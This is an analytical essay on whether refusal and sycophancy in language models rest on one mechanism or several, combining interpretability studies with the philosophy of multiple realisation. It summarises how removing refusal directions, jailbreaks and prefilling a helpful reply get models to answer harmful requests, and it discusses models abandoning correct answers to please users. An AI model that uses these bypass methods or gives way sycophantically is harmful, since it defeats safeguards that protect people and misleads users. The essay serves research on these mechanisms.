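Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set two conditions for a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A *concept cone* contains every direction of the form

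*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where the *b*s are at right angles to one another and the λs are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Negative values are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. With two *b*s, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions increased.

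A cone of refusal directions could exist even if refusal had only one mechanism. Suppose later layers respond only to activity along a single direction *u*, and the model refuses when that activity is high enough. Five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 (about 0.45) with *u*. Adding any of them, or any mixture of them, would then make the model more likely to refuse.

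The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain this way. If the relevant activity lies along *u*, removing one of the five directions takes away only a fifth of it, which would stop refusal only if the model was already close to its threshold. The directions at the edges of the cone should therefore be the weakest, and Wollschläger and colleagues did find that these tend to fail first.

### Representational independence

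Directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Let *x* be a layer's activations, and let *x*₋μ be the activations in the same layer when researchers remove the direction μ throughout the network. Two directions λ and μ are *representationally independent* if, in every layer,

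cos(*x*, λ) = cos(*x*₋μ, λ),

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In other words, removing either direction makes no difference to how strongly the other is present.

The search found several directions that nearly met this condition with one another and with the direction found by averaging. Removing any one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, though each new direction tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects accumulated when several were removed together, and removing four or more reduced refusal more than removing the averaged direction did. Removing several averaged directions from different layers produced no such gain.

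Wollschläger and colleagues infer that several mechanisms drive refusal. If the directions all reflected one mechanism, disturbing one should have affected the others, and removing a second should have had little further effect. They also found inputs that weakened one of the independent directions, which shows that text can affect it.

But the two parts of the summing circuit described earlier would pass the same tests, although neither alone is enough to produce the full-strength disposition. So showing that two signals are independent before they meet doesn't show that each would be enough on its own.

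### Would the remaining directions be enough?

If refusal had several whole bases, it should survive the loss of one. But Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing the averaged direction made refusal collapse in four ordinary models, whatever other directions the models had. Six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusal) also weakened this direction. These results favour partial over whole plural realisation.

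Coalson and Hong then trained models to refuse in more than one way. In each round, they found a refusal direction, disabled it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. After ten rounds, a Llama 3 8B model gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests when all ten directions were disabled. The figure was 97% for a comparison model trained with only the newest direction disabled in each round.

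Something other than those ten directions must produce the remaining refusals. Coalson and Hong suspect a mechanism that direction-based methods cannot detect, since the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests. The earlier directions differ in what masks them, as the two poisons in Paterson's vial do. Two kinds of jailbreak reduced activity along the first two directions by 53–58%, but only by 25–45% along the next three. A network can therefore have a working backup for refusal, but these models acquired theirs through deliberate training.

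Studies of individual parts have also reported redundancy, though the word can mean different things. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of four models write the refusal direction. Blocking that direction in the output of 28–48% of the parts had 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Blocking it in all the other parts had almost no effect in a Gemma and a Phi model (1.6% and 3.3%), but a larger one in a Mistral and a Qwen model (17.8% and 34.6%). Siu and colleagues suggest that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly. But if either group of parts could sustain refusal alone, blocking the direction in just one group should change little. In the Qwen model, blocking it in either group reduced refusal, so the two groups seem to add to each other's effect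 rather than serve as backups.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) worked with weights rather than activations, setting selected rows to zero to make models refuse more requests about hate and crime. Two selection methods chose largely different rows, yet both increased refusals. This is a third kind of redundancy, because *removing* the weights produced the refusals. The basis of those refusals must lie in the remaining weights, and the deleted rows more likely masked it. Eswar and colleagues say that their test doesn't identify a unique or necessary mechanism.

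### Eleven kinds of refusal

These studies mainly concern harmful requests, but models decline other requests too. A model may say it can't listen to a recording, has no childhood to describe, or needs essential information that a question leaves out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts. Six concerned safety, prohibited content or professional advice, and four concerned abilities the model lacks or questions it can't answer as asked. The eleventh came from a dataset that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

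For each set, the researchers computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B by subtracting average activations on 32 harmless prompts from those on 32 prompts that called for refusal. In Gemma, the cosines between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and the dataset of similar-sounding pairs) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). Sampling error can't explain this range, since directions from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

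A cosine of 0.5 doesn't mean that two kinds of refusal are half alike, however. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Let *A* and *B* be the average activations for two kinds of refusal and *C* the average for harmless prompts, all measured from a common centre. If the three are at right angles and equally long, the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common, but the cosine between *A* − *C* and *B* − *C* is still

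|*C*|² / (√2|*C*| × √2|*C*|) = ½.

The typical values are therefore weak evidence for either a shared mechanism or separate ones. The way the directions cluster is more informative, with safety grouped with prohibited content, and missing abilities with missing information.

### One control knob?

Joad and colleagues then steered the models with each direction. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse roughly 90% to 100% of requests, including harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the directions work like a single control knob, since each affects whether the model refuses in nearly the same way. But the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates, and it raised Llama's only to 65% for harmful requests and 70% for harmless ones.

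Refusal rates close to 100% can hide large differences. A rate of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and 99.99% to log-odds of 9.2, but a test with 100 prompts would rarely distinguish them. Gemma's refusal rates at lower strengths show that the directions are not equally powerful. The table gives the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused.

| Direction computed from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
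|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Requests for abilities it lacks | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| General safety | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Crime | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the directions' effects become nearly identical as strength increases. Saturation therefore hid differences between them, but these may be only differences of degree. If later layers respond along one direction, a direction that overlaps less with it will need more strength to have the same effect. A fairer test would match the directions by how many harmful requests they make the model refuse, then compare their effects on harmless requests. The existing figures can't settle this because Gemma already refused at least 89% of harmful requests at the lowest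 strength tested.

The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma answered a question about stealing from an old lady by explaining that an AI cannot steal. All its classified refusals with this direction cited its own limitations, whereas most of those with the safety directions cited harm. In Llama, the direction for the same type of request most often produced refusals citing safety, so the link between direction and reason varies between models.

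Removing directions gave less uniform results. When the researchers removed a direction derived from safety requests, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused between 11% and 49% of requests in the four sets about missing abilities or information. This is a single dissociation, and the test used requests that Gemma had refused, so some of the variation in Llama and Qwen may have existed before the direction was removed.

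In a separate test on a mixture of requests, removing any one of the eleven directions stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. Removing a direction computed from a broader selection of prompts stopped 81%, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared core. But that was their best result, and five directions computed from even mixtures of all eleven kinds of refusal stopped only 46% on average. The choice of examples also seems to matter a lot, since two directions computed from safety prompts in the same dataset stopped 2% and 76% of refusals. Poor transfer from one kind of refusal to another is therefore not clear evidence that the kinds have different mechanisms.

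### A shared core and specific tails

Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions have in common by using sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into latents. For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents in each of three layers by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on harmless ones the model answered. They then compared the top 1,000 in each list. Most of these latents appeared in all eleven lists. A smaller number appeared in only one or a few, including latents associated with legal disclaimers or with short replies such as "I don't understand".

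The size of the core is uncertain. The paper counts 878 to 893 latents common to all eleven lists in each layer, but it also reports pairs of lists that share only 731 to 787. A core common to all the lists can't be larger than the overlap between any two. Using lists of 1,000 latents may also exaggerate how much the kinds of refusal share. Only a few latents are active at once, so a long list could include many that responded to neither sort of request, and the same inactive latents could fill the bottom of every list. Comparing these lists with lists for a distinction unrelated to refusal would show how much overlap to expect anyway.

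Steering provides better evidence that some shared latents affect refusal. Directions built from only ten latents reproduced much of the effect, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. But the researchers read the activations just before the reply began, when refusal may already have been determined. Different mechanisms could still have activated the same latents by that point.

Joad and colleagues also cite Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. These look like backups, but Coalson and Hong's results suggest that any backups in ordinary models are too weak to preserve refusal when the main direction is removed.

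### Judging a request and refusing it

A model might refuse a request because it has classified the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model then accepted it. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

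Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact.

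When a model refuses a request because it judges it harmful, the judgement and the refusal are two stages in series. Neither stage is enough alone, because a model can judge a request harmful and still comply, and the refusal stage needs something to trigger it. Together they form one basis, as the fuel and flint of a cigarette lighter do. Researchers can trigger the second stage artificially, but that doesn't make it a separate basis for the model's ordinary refusals. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions more closely together, which strengthens the link between the stages without adding a second route to refusal.

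The harmless requests that a model mistakenly refuses are more useful for working out how many mechanisms refusal rests on. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, these requests tended to cluster with other harmless requests at the first point and with refused requests at the second. Something other than a judgement of harm may therefore have triggered the refusals, which would mean that the refusal stage has at least two inputs.

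### One basis, several bases or several dispositions?

Refusal may have one basis with minor variations. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) supports this. It found that refusal directions obtained in different ways acted through similar, interchangeable circuits that used about 10% of the model's connections. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that only one of the several latents making up a refusal direction carried its causal effect, by promoting an opening word such as "As". But both results concern what happens once a refusal direction is active, and they don't show how ordinary requests activate it.

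The steps that lead to the refusal direction seem to vary. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the direction back to features that depended on the prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. Different topics could still lead to a single judgement of harm, which would make them different inputs to one mechanism. A request to transcribe a recording that the model can't hear is less likely to involve that judgement.

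If refusal means declining to do what the user asks, it may have several mechanisms that share a final stage. A judgement of harm would produce some refusals and recognition of missing abilities or information would produce others, so the realisation would be disjunctive. To confirm this, researchers would need a double dissociation, in which disabling the harm judgement stopped only safety refusals and disabling the other mechanism stopped only the rest. Joad and colleagues' removal of the safety direction provides at most half of that evidence.

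Refusal may instead be several dispositions that share a name. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes refusals because a model is unable to comply from refusals because it ought not to. A model that can't hear a recording and reports this accurately could still do so even if it helped with every crime it was asked about. The two kinds of refusal occur in response to different requests and usually come with different reasons. They may share a final stage, but that would not settle whether they are one trait.

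The case for several mechanisms is much weaker for harmful requests alone. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly the same in Gemma, and in ordinary models removing one direction is enough to make refusal collapse. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are most likely parts of one mechanism, unless further experiments show that some can sustain refusal without the others.

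## Is a trait with several bases a real property or only a shared word?

Refusals of harmful requests and refusals of impossible ones may have only a name in common. Some philosophers take a similar view of fragility, and even of pain. One of their main reasons is that we may learn nothing about one basis by studying another. This matters to anyone who draws conclusions about a trait in general from tests on one kind of prompt.

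### One imprecise word for many properties

John Heil holds that fragile things have a "range of similar properties all satisfying a single, moderately imprecise predicate" (quoted by Paterson). A wine glass has one of these properties and an eggshell has another, but the word "fragile" doesn't distinguish them. Heil can therefore identify each property with its own basis. The 1982 argument from different materials requires a single property that rests on two structures, and Heil denies that such a property exists.

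This view rejects the assumption, which Heil and Robb (2003) state in *Mental properties*, that a word can apply truly to several things only by naming one genuine property they all have. The assumption is doubtful as a general rule. Dandelions and bindweed are both weeds, but botanists don't look for a property of weediness to explain how the two plants grow.

Heil's view still allows that the glass really is fragile, because the glass has a property that would make it break. Armstrong went further in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that calling a glass fragile is a short way of saying that, given the laws of nature, we can infer from a blow that the glass would break. It doesn't ascribe an additional property to the glass.

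On Heil's view, a model that gives in both to stated opinions and to bare doubt could have two properties, which the word "sycophantic" loosely covers. But he also says that the properties are similar. If they are similar only in making the model give in, he seems to have reintroduced the second-order property under another name. He could reply that things can resemble each other without sharing a further ingredient, as two shades of red do. Experiments would still have to determine how closely two mechanisms resemble each other and what we can infer from the resemblance.

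### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, offers a way to test whether a word picks out a scientific kind. His example is jade, which is not one mineral but two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. The argument runs as follows:

1. A scientific kind must be *projectible*, which means that finding some members of the kind to have a feature gives us reason to expect the feature in the next member.
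2. Suppose we check the records and discover that all the millions of green jade samples were jadeite.
3. The samples are then strong evidence that jadeite is green, but no evidence that nephrite is.
4. "Jade is green" implies both, so the samples have not confirmed it, although every one of them was jade and every one was green.
5. Jade is therefore not projectible, and so not a scientific kind.
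6. Pain has the effects it has because of the physical states that realise it. If these states differ greatly between humans, reptiles and Martians, pain is like jade, and is not a scientific kind either.

*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical example of what would go wrong if we ignored the third step. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, these patients would be evidence that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. We could then conclude that it helps people with lupus, even though none of them had taken it.

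Kim's argument applies only if the realisers are very different, a premise he takes from his opponents. One might object that we can split any kind into groups, just as we can split emeralds into African and non-African ones. Kim replies that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the relevant respects, so we can project from one group to the other.

His second argument is about causal powers. Scientists group things into kinds by these powers, and each instance of pain has exactly the powers of the state that realises it. If the realising states have different powers, the instances belong to different kinds. This argument has a similar weakness, because two states can differ in some powers and share others.

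Kim still accepts that people feel pain, just as there are tables and "table" is a useful word, though there are no laws about tables as such. He expects separate sciences of human pain and Martian pain to flourish, each with its own physical explanation. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly argues that if psychological words name functional properties with many realisers, the psychologies of humans, apes and robots must be different sciences.

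This solution works less well for a single network. Kim restricts each science to a species or a type of physical structure, assuming that everything of that type realises pain in the same way. He briefly considers a single system with alternative mechanisms for one state, and allows the state's physical basis to be a disjunction, "this mechanism or that one". But then the problem of jade recurs inside the system. Llama's routes for stated opinions and for bare doubt are in the same weights, so narrowing the type of structure would not separate them. Kim would have to divide sycophancy by route, and we could then apply a finding to a new reply only if we knew which route had produced it.

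Huang and Zhang's results suggest that this difficulty is real, since how readily a model adopted a stated opinion did not predict how readily it gave way to a bare challenge. A researcher who tested only stated opinions could have wrongly generalized to bare challenges, just as someone who had studied only jadeite could wrongly generalize to all jade, which also includes nephrite.

### What monetary exchanges have in common

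*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974), the classic defence of kinds with mixed realisers, predates Kim's attack. It discusses Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque, so a physical description that covered them all would be a long and unsystematic list. Economists can ignore this list because they are not interested in the physical make-up of the exchanges. If they recognised a separate kind of money for every physical form, they could rid their laws of exceptions, but they would lose the generalisations they wanted to state.

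Fodor expects the laws of economics and psychology to have exceptions, and lower-level sciences to explain those exceptions. Suppose sycophantic models generally give worse advice to users who sound confident. A model whose sycophancy came only from a mechanism that responds to doubt might be an exception. We could explain the exception by describing that mechanism and still keep the generalisation for most models.

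But if the laws of nature ensure that creatures are in pain exactly when they are in one of the physical states on the list, Kim asks, why should pain be fit to appear in laws when the list is not? Fodor answers that combining laws doesn't always produce a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and that friction causes heat, but not that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat. Kim objects that this identifies the problem without solving it, and he seems to be right. The example shows that some disjunctions are unfit for laws, but not how pain can be fit for them if it always accompanies such a disjunction.

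Fodor (1997) returned to the dispute in a second paper called *Special Sciences*. As Block reports, he distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, but creatures unlike any we know, perhaps with silicon brains, could be in pain. Block thinks this helps Kim, since an open-ended list is even less likely to be projectible. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, adds that Fodor wavers over whether the other sciences are independent of physics because of the limits of our knowledge or because of the way the world is. In 1974 he had clearly chosen the way the world is.

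### "Basis A or basis B"

One might try to avoid the dispute by saying that the trait is the property of having basis A or basis B. Kim argues that anyone who accepts the second-order account of dispositions has to say something like this, because having one or other of three properties is exactly the same as having the disjunction of the three.

Defining sycophancy as "A or B" does little for someone who wants to reduce traits to mechanisms. It lets them call sycophancy a property of the network's parts, but A and B are no more alike than before, so researchers still have to study each separately. The list of bases must also be complete. If further training could replace both A and B with a third basis, the model could remain sycophantic without either, so sycophancy is not the same property as "A or B". Kim needs a list of every basis that the laws of nature allow, and nobody could write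 one for sycophancy.

Dismissing disjunctions as artificial doesn't help someone who thinks sycophancy is a real property either. If findings about A don't carry over to B, that limits what we can infer about the trait, whatever we call it. But the "or" is not itself evidence against the trait, since we can describe any property disjunctively, as with the emeralds. What matters is how much A and B have in common and in which respects.

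### What a common role requires

Block accepts much of Kim's argument but doubts that the realisers of a psychological property are as different as both Kim and Fodor assume. Block's "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a particular job. Teacups think and talk in Disney's films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Similarly, eyes have evolved more than once, but every eye needs some material that lets light through without destroying much of the information it carries. Evolution, learning and deliberate design all favour things that do a job well, and all are subject to these limits.

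Different realisers can share features that their common role requires. Block contrasts these with features peculiar to one realiser. His main example of a shared feature comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how readily people and animals treat a new stimulus like a familiar one. As the two stimuli become less alike, this tendency falls along roughly the same exponential curve in pigeons judging colours and in people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build in such a curve. We can therefore expect to find it in other creatures, whatever their brains are like.

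By contrast, people who have lost a hand may feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand. This happens because the brain areas for the hand and cheek are next to each other, and signals from the cheek spread into the area the hand no longer uses. We have much less reason to expect this in a creature with a differently arranged brain.

Block even thinks that Kim overstates the case of jade. Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade largely because of how they look, and there is probably a limited number of ways for a stone to look like that. So a million green samples of jadeite give us some reason to expect nephrite to be green, but little reason to expect a deeper similarity.

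Something similar may be true of mechanisms in a network. Training rewards a model's replies, whatever mechanism produces them. If people's ratings encouraged two mechanisms for agreement, we might expect both to produce the kind of agreement raters liked. We would have less reason to expect them to use the same layers, or to be affected in the same way when a researcher removes a given attention head.

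Block admits that nobody knows how strong the constraints are, so nobody knows how far Kim is wrong. He expects them to be weak for simple functions, such as a pen's, and stronger for complex ones. In networks they may depend more on how exact the task is. Modular addition may allow very few solutions, if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that trained networks nearly always find versions of the same one. A less exact task, such as telling users what they want to hear, probably allows many more.

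### An invented test of projection

In an invented example, a model abandons a correct answer on 40% of prompts in which the user names a wrong answer (opinion prompts) and on 40% of prompts in which the user merely asks whether it is sure (doubt prompts). Researchers then change some of the model's weights, and the rate falls to 5% on opinion prompts but only to 38% on doubt prompts. If they used 400 prompts of each kind both before and after the change, the two-point fall could easily be due to chance, but the 35-point fall could not.

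Before the change, a single number described the model's behaviour on any mixture of these prompts. The table shows that this is no longer true.

| Mixture of prompts | Rate before the change | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% opinion, 10% doubt | 40% | 8% |
| 50% opinion, 50% doubt | 40% | 22% |
| 10% opinion, 90% doubt | 40% | 35% |

Several generalisations about the trait fail. The change doesn't stop the model from abandoning correct answers, though a team that tested only opinion prompts would probably report that it does. Something that lowers one rate may not lower the other. A score from one mixture of prompts no longer predicts the score on another, so the developers can't rely on their own test if their users mostly express doubt.

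Other generalisations still hold because they depend on the reply and not on what produced it. Users who trust the model's final answer will be misled in either case, and a program that compares the model's first answer with its last will detect both kinds of reversal. Gresham's law is similar in that it holds whether people pay in beads or by cheque.

An instruction to stand by correct answers might reduce both rates equally, but this has not been tested. If it did, findings about that instruction would carry over from opinion prompts to doubt prompts, even though findings about the weights do not. The two rates were equal at the start, but this is only weak evidence that the instruction would reduce them equally, because two quite different mechanisms could happen to have the same strength.

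The example doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms, because the researchers could have cut one of two inputs to a single mechanism and got the same figures. The same generalisations fail in either case, so we can find out how far a trait is projectible without first knowing how many bases it has.

### Kinds by degree

Block concludes that "kinds are relative and graded". Whether a category is a kind depends on which features we want to project, and a category can be more or less of a kind. In the invented model, abandoning correct answers is a good kind for studying the harm to users, but a poor one for deciding which weights to change. If the change had also cut the rate on doubt prompts to 20%, the category would have been a somewhat better kind for the second purpose, because findings about one sort of prompt would have partly carried over to the other.

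This seems the most plausible view of traits with several bases, and it explains why Fodor and Kim both have convincing examples. Fodor's generalisations are about what people do with money, which depends little on what the money is made of, whereas most of what mineralogists want to know about a stone depends on its structure.

Kim would probably reject this conclusion, because he sorts kinds by their causal powers. Block finds it hard to see how a property could be a cause only to some degree, and he suggests separating the kinds we can generalize from and the kinds that act as causes. Kim could accept that separation and say that only the second sort are real kinds. A follower of Kim would then treat "sycophancy" as a convenient label for two mechanisms that cause the behavior.

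Fodor would object for a different reason. He allowed that a kind belongs to a particular science, but on his account a term either appears in that science's laws or does not, so being a kind is not a matter of degree. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that having many realisers disqualifies psychological kinds, so he would have less need of a compromise.

Heil could agree that the bases of a trait are similar to varying degrees, and that the more alike two bases are, the more we can infer about one from the other. He would still deny that they all realise one property. His disagreement with Block on this point would not change what either should expect from any experiment on a network.

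## What would make several mechanisms one trait?

Suppose a model gives in to stated opinions through one mechanism and to bare doubt through another. Neither Heil's view nor Block's settles what connection between the mechanisms would justify calling them bases of a single trait. They might do the same job, share a part, come from the same training, sustain each other, or belong to one character that the model represents. Two mechanisms can be connected in one of these ways and not in the others.

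### The same role

On the second-order view, two mechanisms are bases of one trait if they produce the same manifestation in response to the same stimuli. The vial of two poisons is the strongest example in support of this criterion, because when we call the vial deadly, we seem to mean only the effect that both poisons have on people who drink them.

The criterion fails if we consider too few stimuli. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right. A model might say yes because it defers to users, or because it has stored the wrong capital. Both mechanisms produce the same reply, but a stored error isn't sycophancy. If the user named Melbourne instead, deference would push the model towards Melbourne, while the stored error would still push it towards Sydney.

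This repair requires someone to choose a range of prompts, and that choice can determine whether two mechanisms have one role or two. Over a wide enough range, almost any two mechanisms will differ somewhere, just as the two poisons differ when a drinker is resistant to one of them. Mechanisms still seem to need the same role to count as one trait, even if having the same role isn't sufficient. Two mechanisms with entirely different effects would not be bases of one disposition, however much else they shared.

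### A shared component

The philosopher Carl Craver discussed a stricter rule in 2009, under which we should split a cluster of properties if more than one mechanism explains it, and lump two supposed kinds together if one mechanism explains both. Taken literally, this rule would mean that no trait has two mechanisms. But Craver also argued that convention plays a part in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins. A more lenient rule would count two routes as bases of one trait if they pass through a common part.

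The best case for this rule comes from work on understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes memorising facts from what it calls principled understanding, in which a model finds a compact circuit that connects the facts. A network that has memorised a thousand sums has something like a thousand small abilities. If it starts working out all the sums with one circuit, it is natural to say it has a single ability to add.

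However, mechanisms can share a part without serving the same trait. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models keep track of different contexts. A flower might be red in reality but purple in a portrait. They searched for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that would control how a model handled one type of context (beliefs, fictions, counterfactuals or times). In three families of models, a subspace trained on one type also controlled the others far better than random subspaces did. Yet handling fiction and handling the past are not one trait, unless the trait is something as general as the ability to keep contexts apart.

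Sycophancy raises the same difficulty. The routes for stated opinions and for bare doubt probably both end in the answer-retrieval heads. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of these heads. The classifiers recovered the correct answer when the user had expressed no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when the user had stated one. If sharing these heads were enough to make several mechanisms one trait, giving in to a user and answering correctly would be the same trait.

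The shared part therefore has to be fairly specific to the behaviours being grouped. To test this, researchers could adapt the method of Steele and colleagues. They would train a subspace to control whether a model gives in to a stated opinion, then test whether it also controls the response to bare doubt and whether it affects answers to plain questions. Suppose that changing the activations in this subspace cut the rate of giving in from 40% to 10% for both kinds of pressure. If the model still answered 90% of plain questions correctly, as before, the subspace would be specific to giving in. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the subspace would be involved in answering questions in general.

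### A shared origin

Two mechanisms could also count as one trait because the same training pressure produced them. Suppose the people who rate a model's replies prefer replies that make them feel clever. Rewarding those replies might strengthen one mechanism for deferring to opinions and another for praising poems. The common origin would explain why the model has both, and we could expect better instructions to the raters to have weakened both.

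*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, describes a more extreme possibility. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple routine that picks whichever character engages a particular user, such as a flatterer for one and a provocateur for another. None of the characters would aim to engage users. The replies might have little in common except the reward that shaped them and the routine that picks the characters, but it would be natural to say that the model has a tendency to keep people talking.

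The same essay compares the reuse of mechanisms in training to the evolution of forelimbs. Vertebrates inherited the same basic bones from a common ancestor, and evolution adapted them for different purposes. The comparison also shows that a common origin isn't enough to make several mechanisms one trait. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper share an origin, but flying and swimming are different abilities. Similarly, a single round of training may teach a model both to be polite and to write tidy code. The pressure to predict the next token helped produce almost everything a language model does, so that origin can't be used to distinguish one trait from another.

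If exact duplicates have the same dispositions, as Lewis held, there is a deeper objection to requiring a shared origin. A random number generator could, by chance, produce the exact weights of a trained model. The copy would respond to every prompt with the same probabilities, but no training pressure would have produced its mechanisms. If a single trait required a shared origin, the original could have one trait where the copy had two. It seems better to treat the origin as an explanation of why a model has certain mechanisms than as what makes them bases of one trait.

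Origins still matter to developers, and researchers can investigate them by repeating the training. They could train several copies of the same base model without suspected causes, such as examples in which raters preferred a reply that deferred to them. If both mechanisms failed to develop, the omitted examples would be a common cause. A simpler experiment would reward one copy only for agreeing with stated opinions, then test whether it also gave in to doubt. A positive result would show that one pressure can produce both tendencies, but not that it did so in an existing model. An existing model's history may be mixed. Most of Llama's important opinion heads were already in place before it was trained as an assistant, and nobody has traced the origin of its pushback heads.

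### Mutual support

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. These are groups of properties that tend to occur together because some of them favour the presence of others, or because underlying mechanisms sustain the whole group. Members of the kind need not have every property in the cluster, and several mechanisms may jointly sustain it.

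De Canson, for example, argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the bodily process behind a disease explains why its symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together. A doctor who observes some of these can therefore predict others. By this criterion, two mechanisms in a model would underlie one trait if they strengthened and weakened together because each helped to sustain the other, or because another process sustained both.

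Within a conversation, one mechanism could plausibly make another more likely to act. Marks and colleagues note that models often go to great lengths to stay consistent with what they have already written. People exploit this by supplying the opening words of a helpful reply to a harmful request, so that the model continues in the same way. Similarly, a model that has accepted a user's opinion in one reply may be more likely to back down in the next. This effect would not by itself keep both mechanisms in the weights during further training.

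Mechanisms can shift together without forming one trait. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination shifted together when researchers fine-tuned models, but few people would conclude that these are one trait. The training data may have encouraged all three, or the directions may overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of 2 units along one also counts as a shift of 1 unit along the other.

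Even if traits really do support one another, they may form a group rather than a single trait. A cough and a fever, for example, can belong to the same disease and still be two symptoms. How tightly a cluster must hold together may also depend on what we want to use it for. Serpico, in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, considers two attempts to improve Boyd's account. One is too thin to justify some of scientists' inferences, while the richer one makes kinds depend partly on human interests, as Boyd's original account did.

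An experiment on mutual support could begin with a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They asked models to answer as particular kinds of people, changed one attribute at a time, and measured how far this shifted the log-odds between two answers. Let *x* be the size of this effect before training and *y* its size afterwards. If training only turned all the effects up or down together, a single multiplier *g* would predict every one of them:

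*y* ≈ *gx*.

They compared this with a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task, using 45 new questions. In the model OLMo-3, separate multipliers reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds, a small improvement that passed their strictest test. Training this model on example answers strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender weakened in all three types of task.

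For sycophancy, *x* and *y* would measure how far an opinion or an expression of doubt shifts the model away from the right answer, before and after training. If a single multiplier predicted both kinds of shift as well as two did, the tendencies would have moved together. The result might depend on the kind of training. Zhou and colleagues examined three models that learned first from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. The error from using a single multiplier was 63–97% as large as the error from assuming no change in the first stage, but only 22–31% as large in the second.

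This would not yet be evidence of mutual support, since one factor can control two mechanisms that do nothing for each other. Researchers would also have to disable one mechanism, continue the training and see whether the other weakened more than it did in an intact copy. The existing evidence is less direct. Huang and Zhang's two rankings of models were not correlated, as they should have been if the two tendencies generally sustained each other.

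### A shared character

A generous person may tip waiters and lend tools to neighbours, and we explain both by the person's character. A language model might have something similar. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns during its initial training to simulate many characters, or *personas*, from the people and machines in its data. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mainly interact with. Two mechanisms could be bases of one trait if a common representation of the Assistant, perhaps as someone eager to please, activated both.

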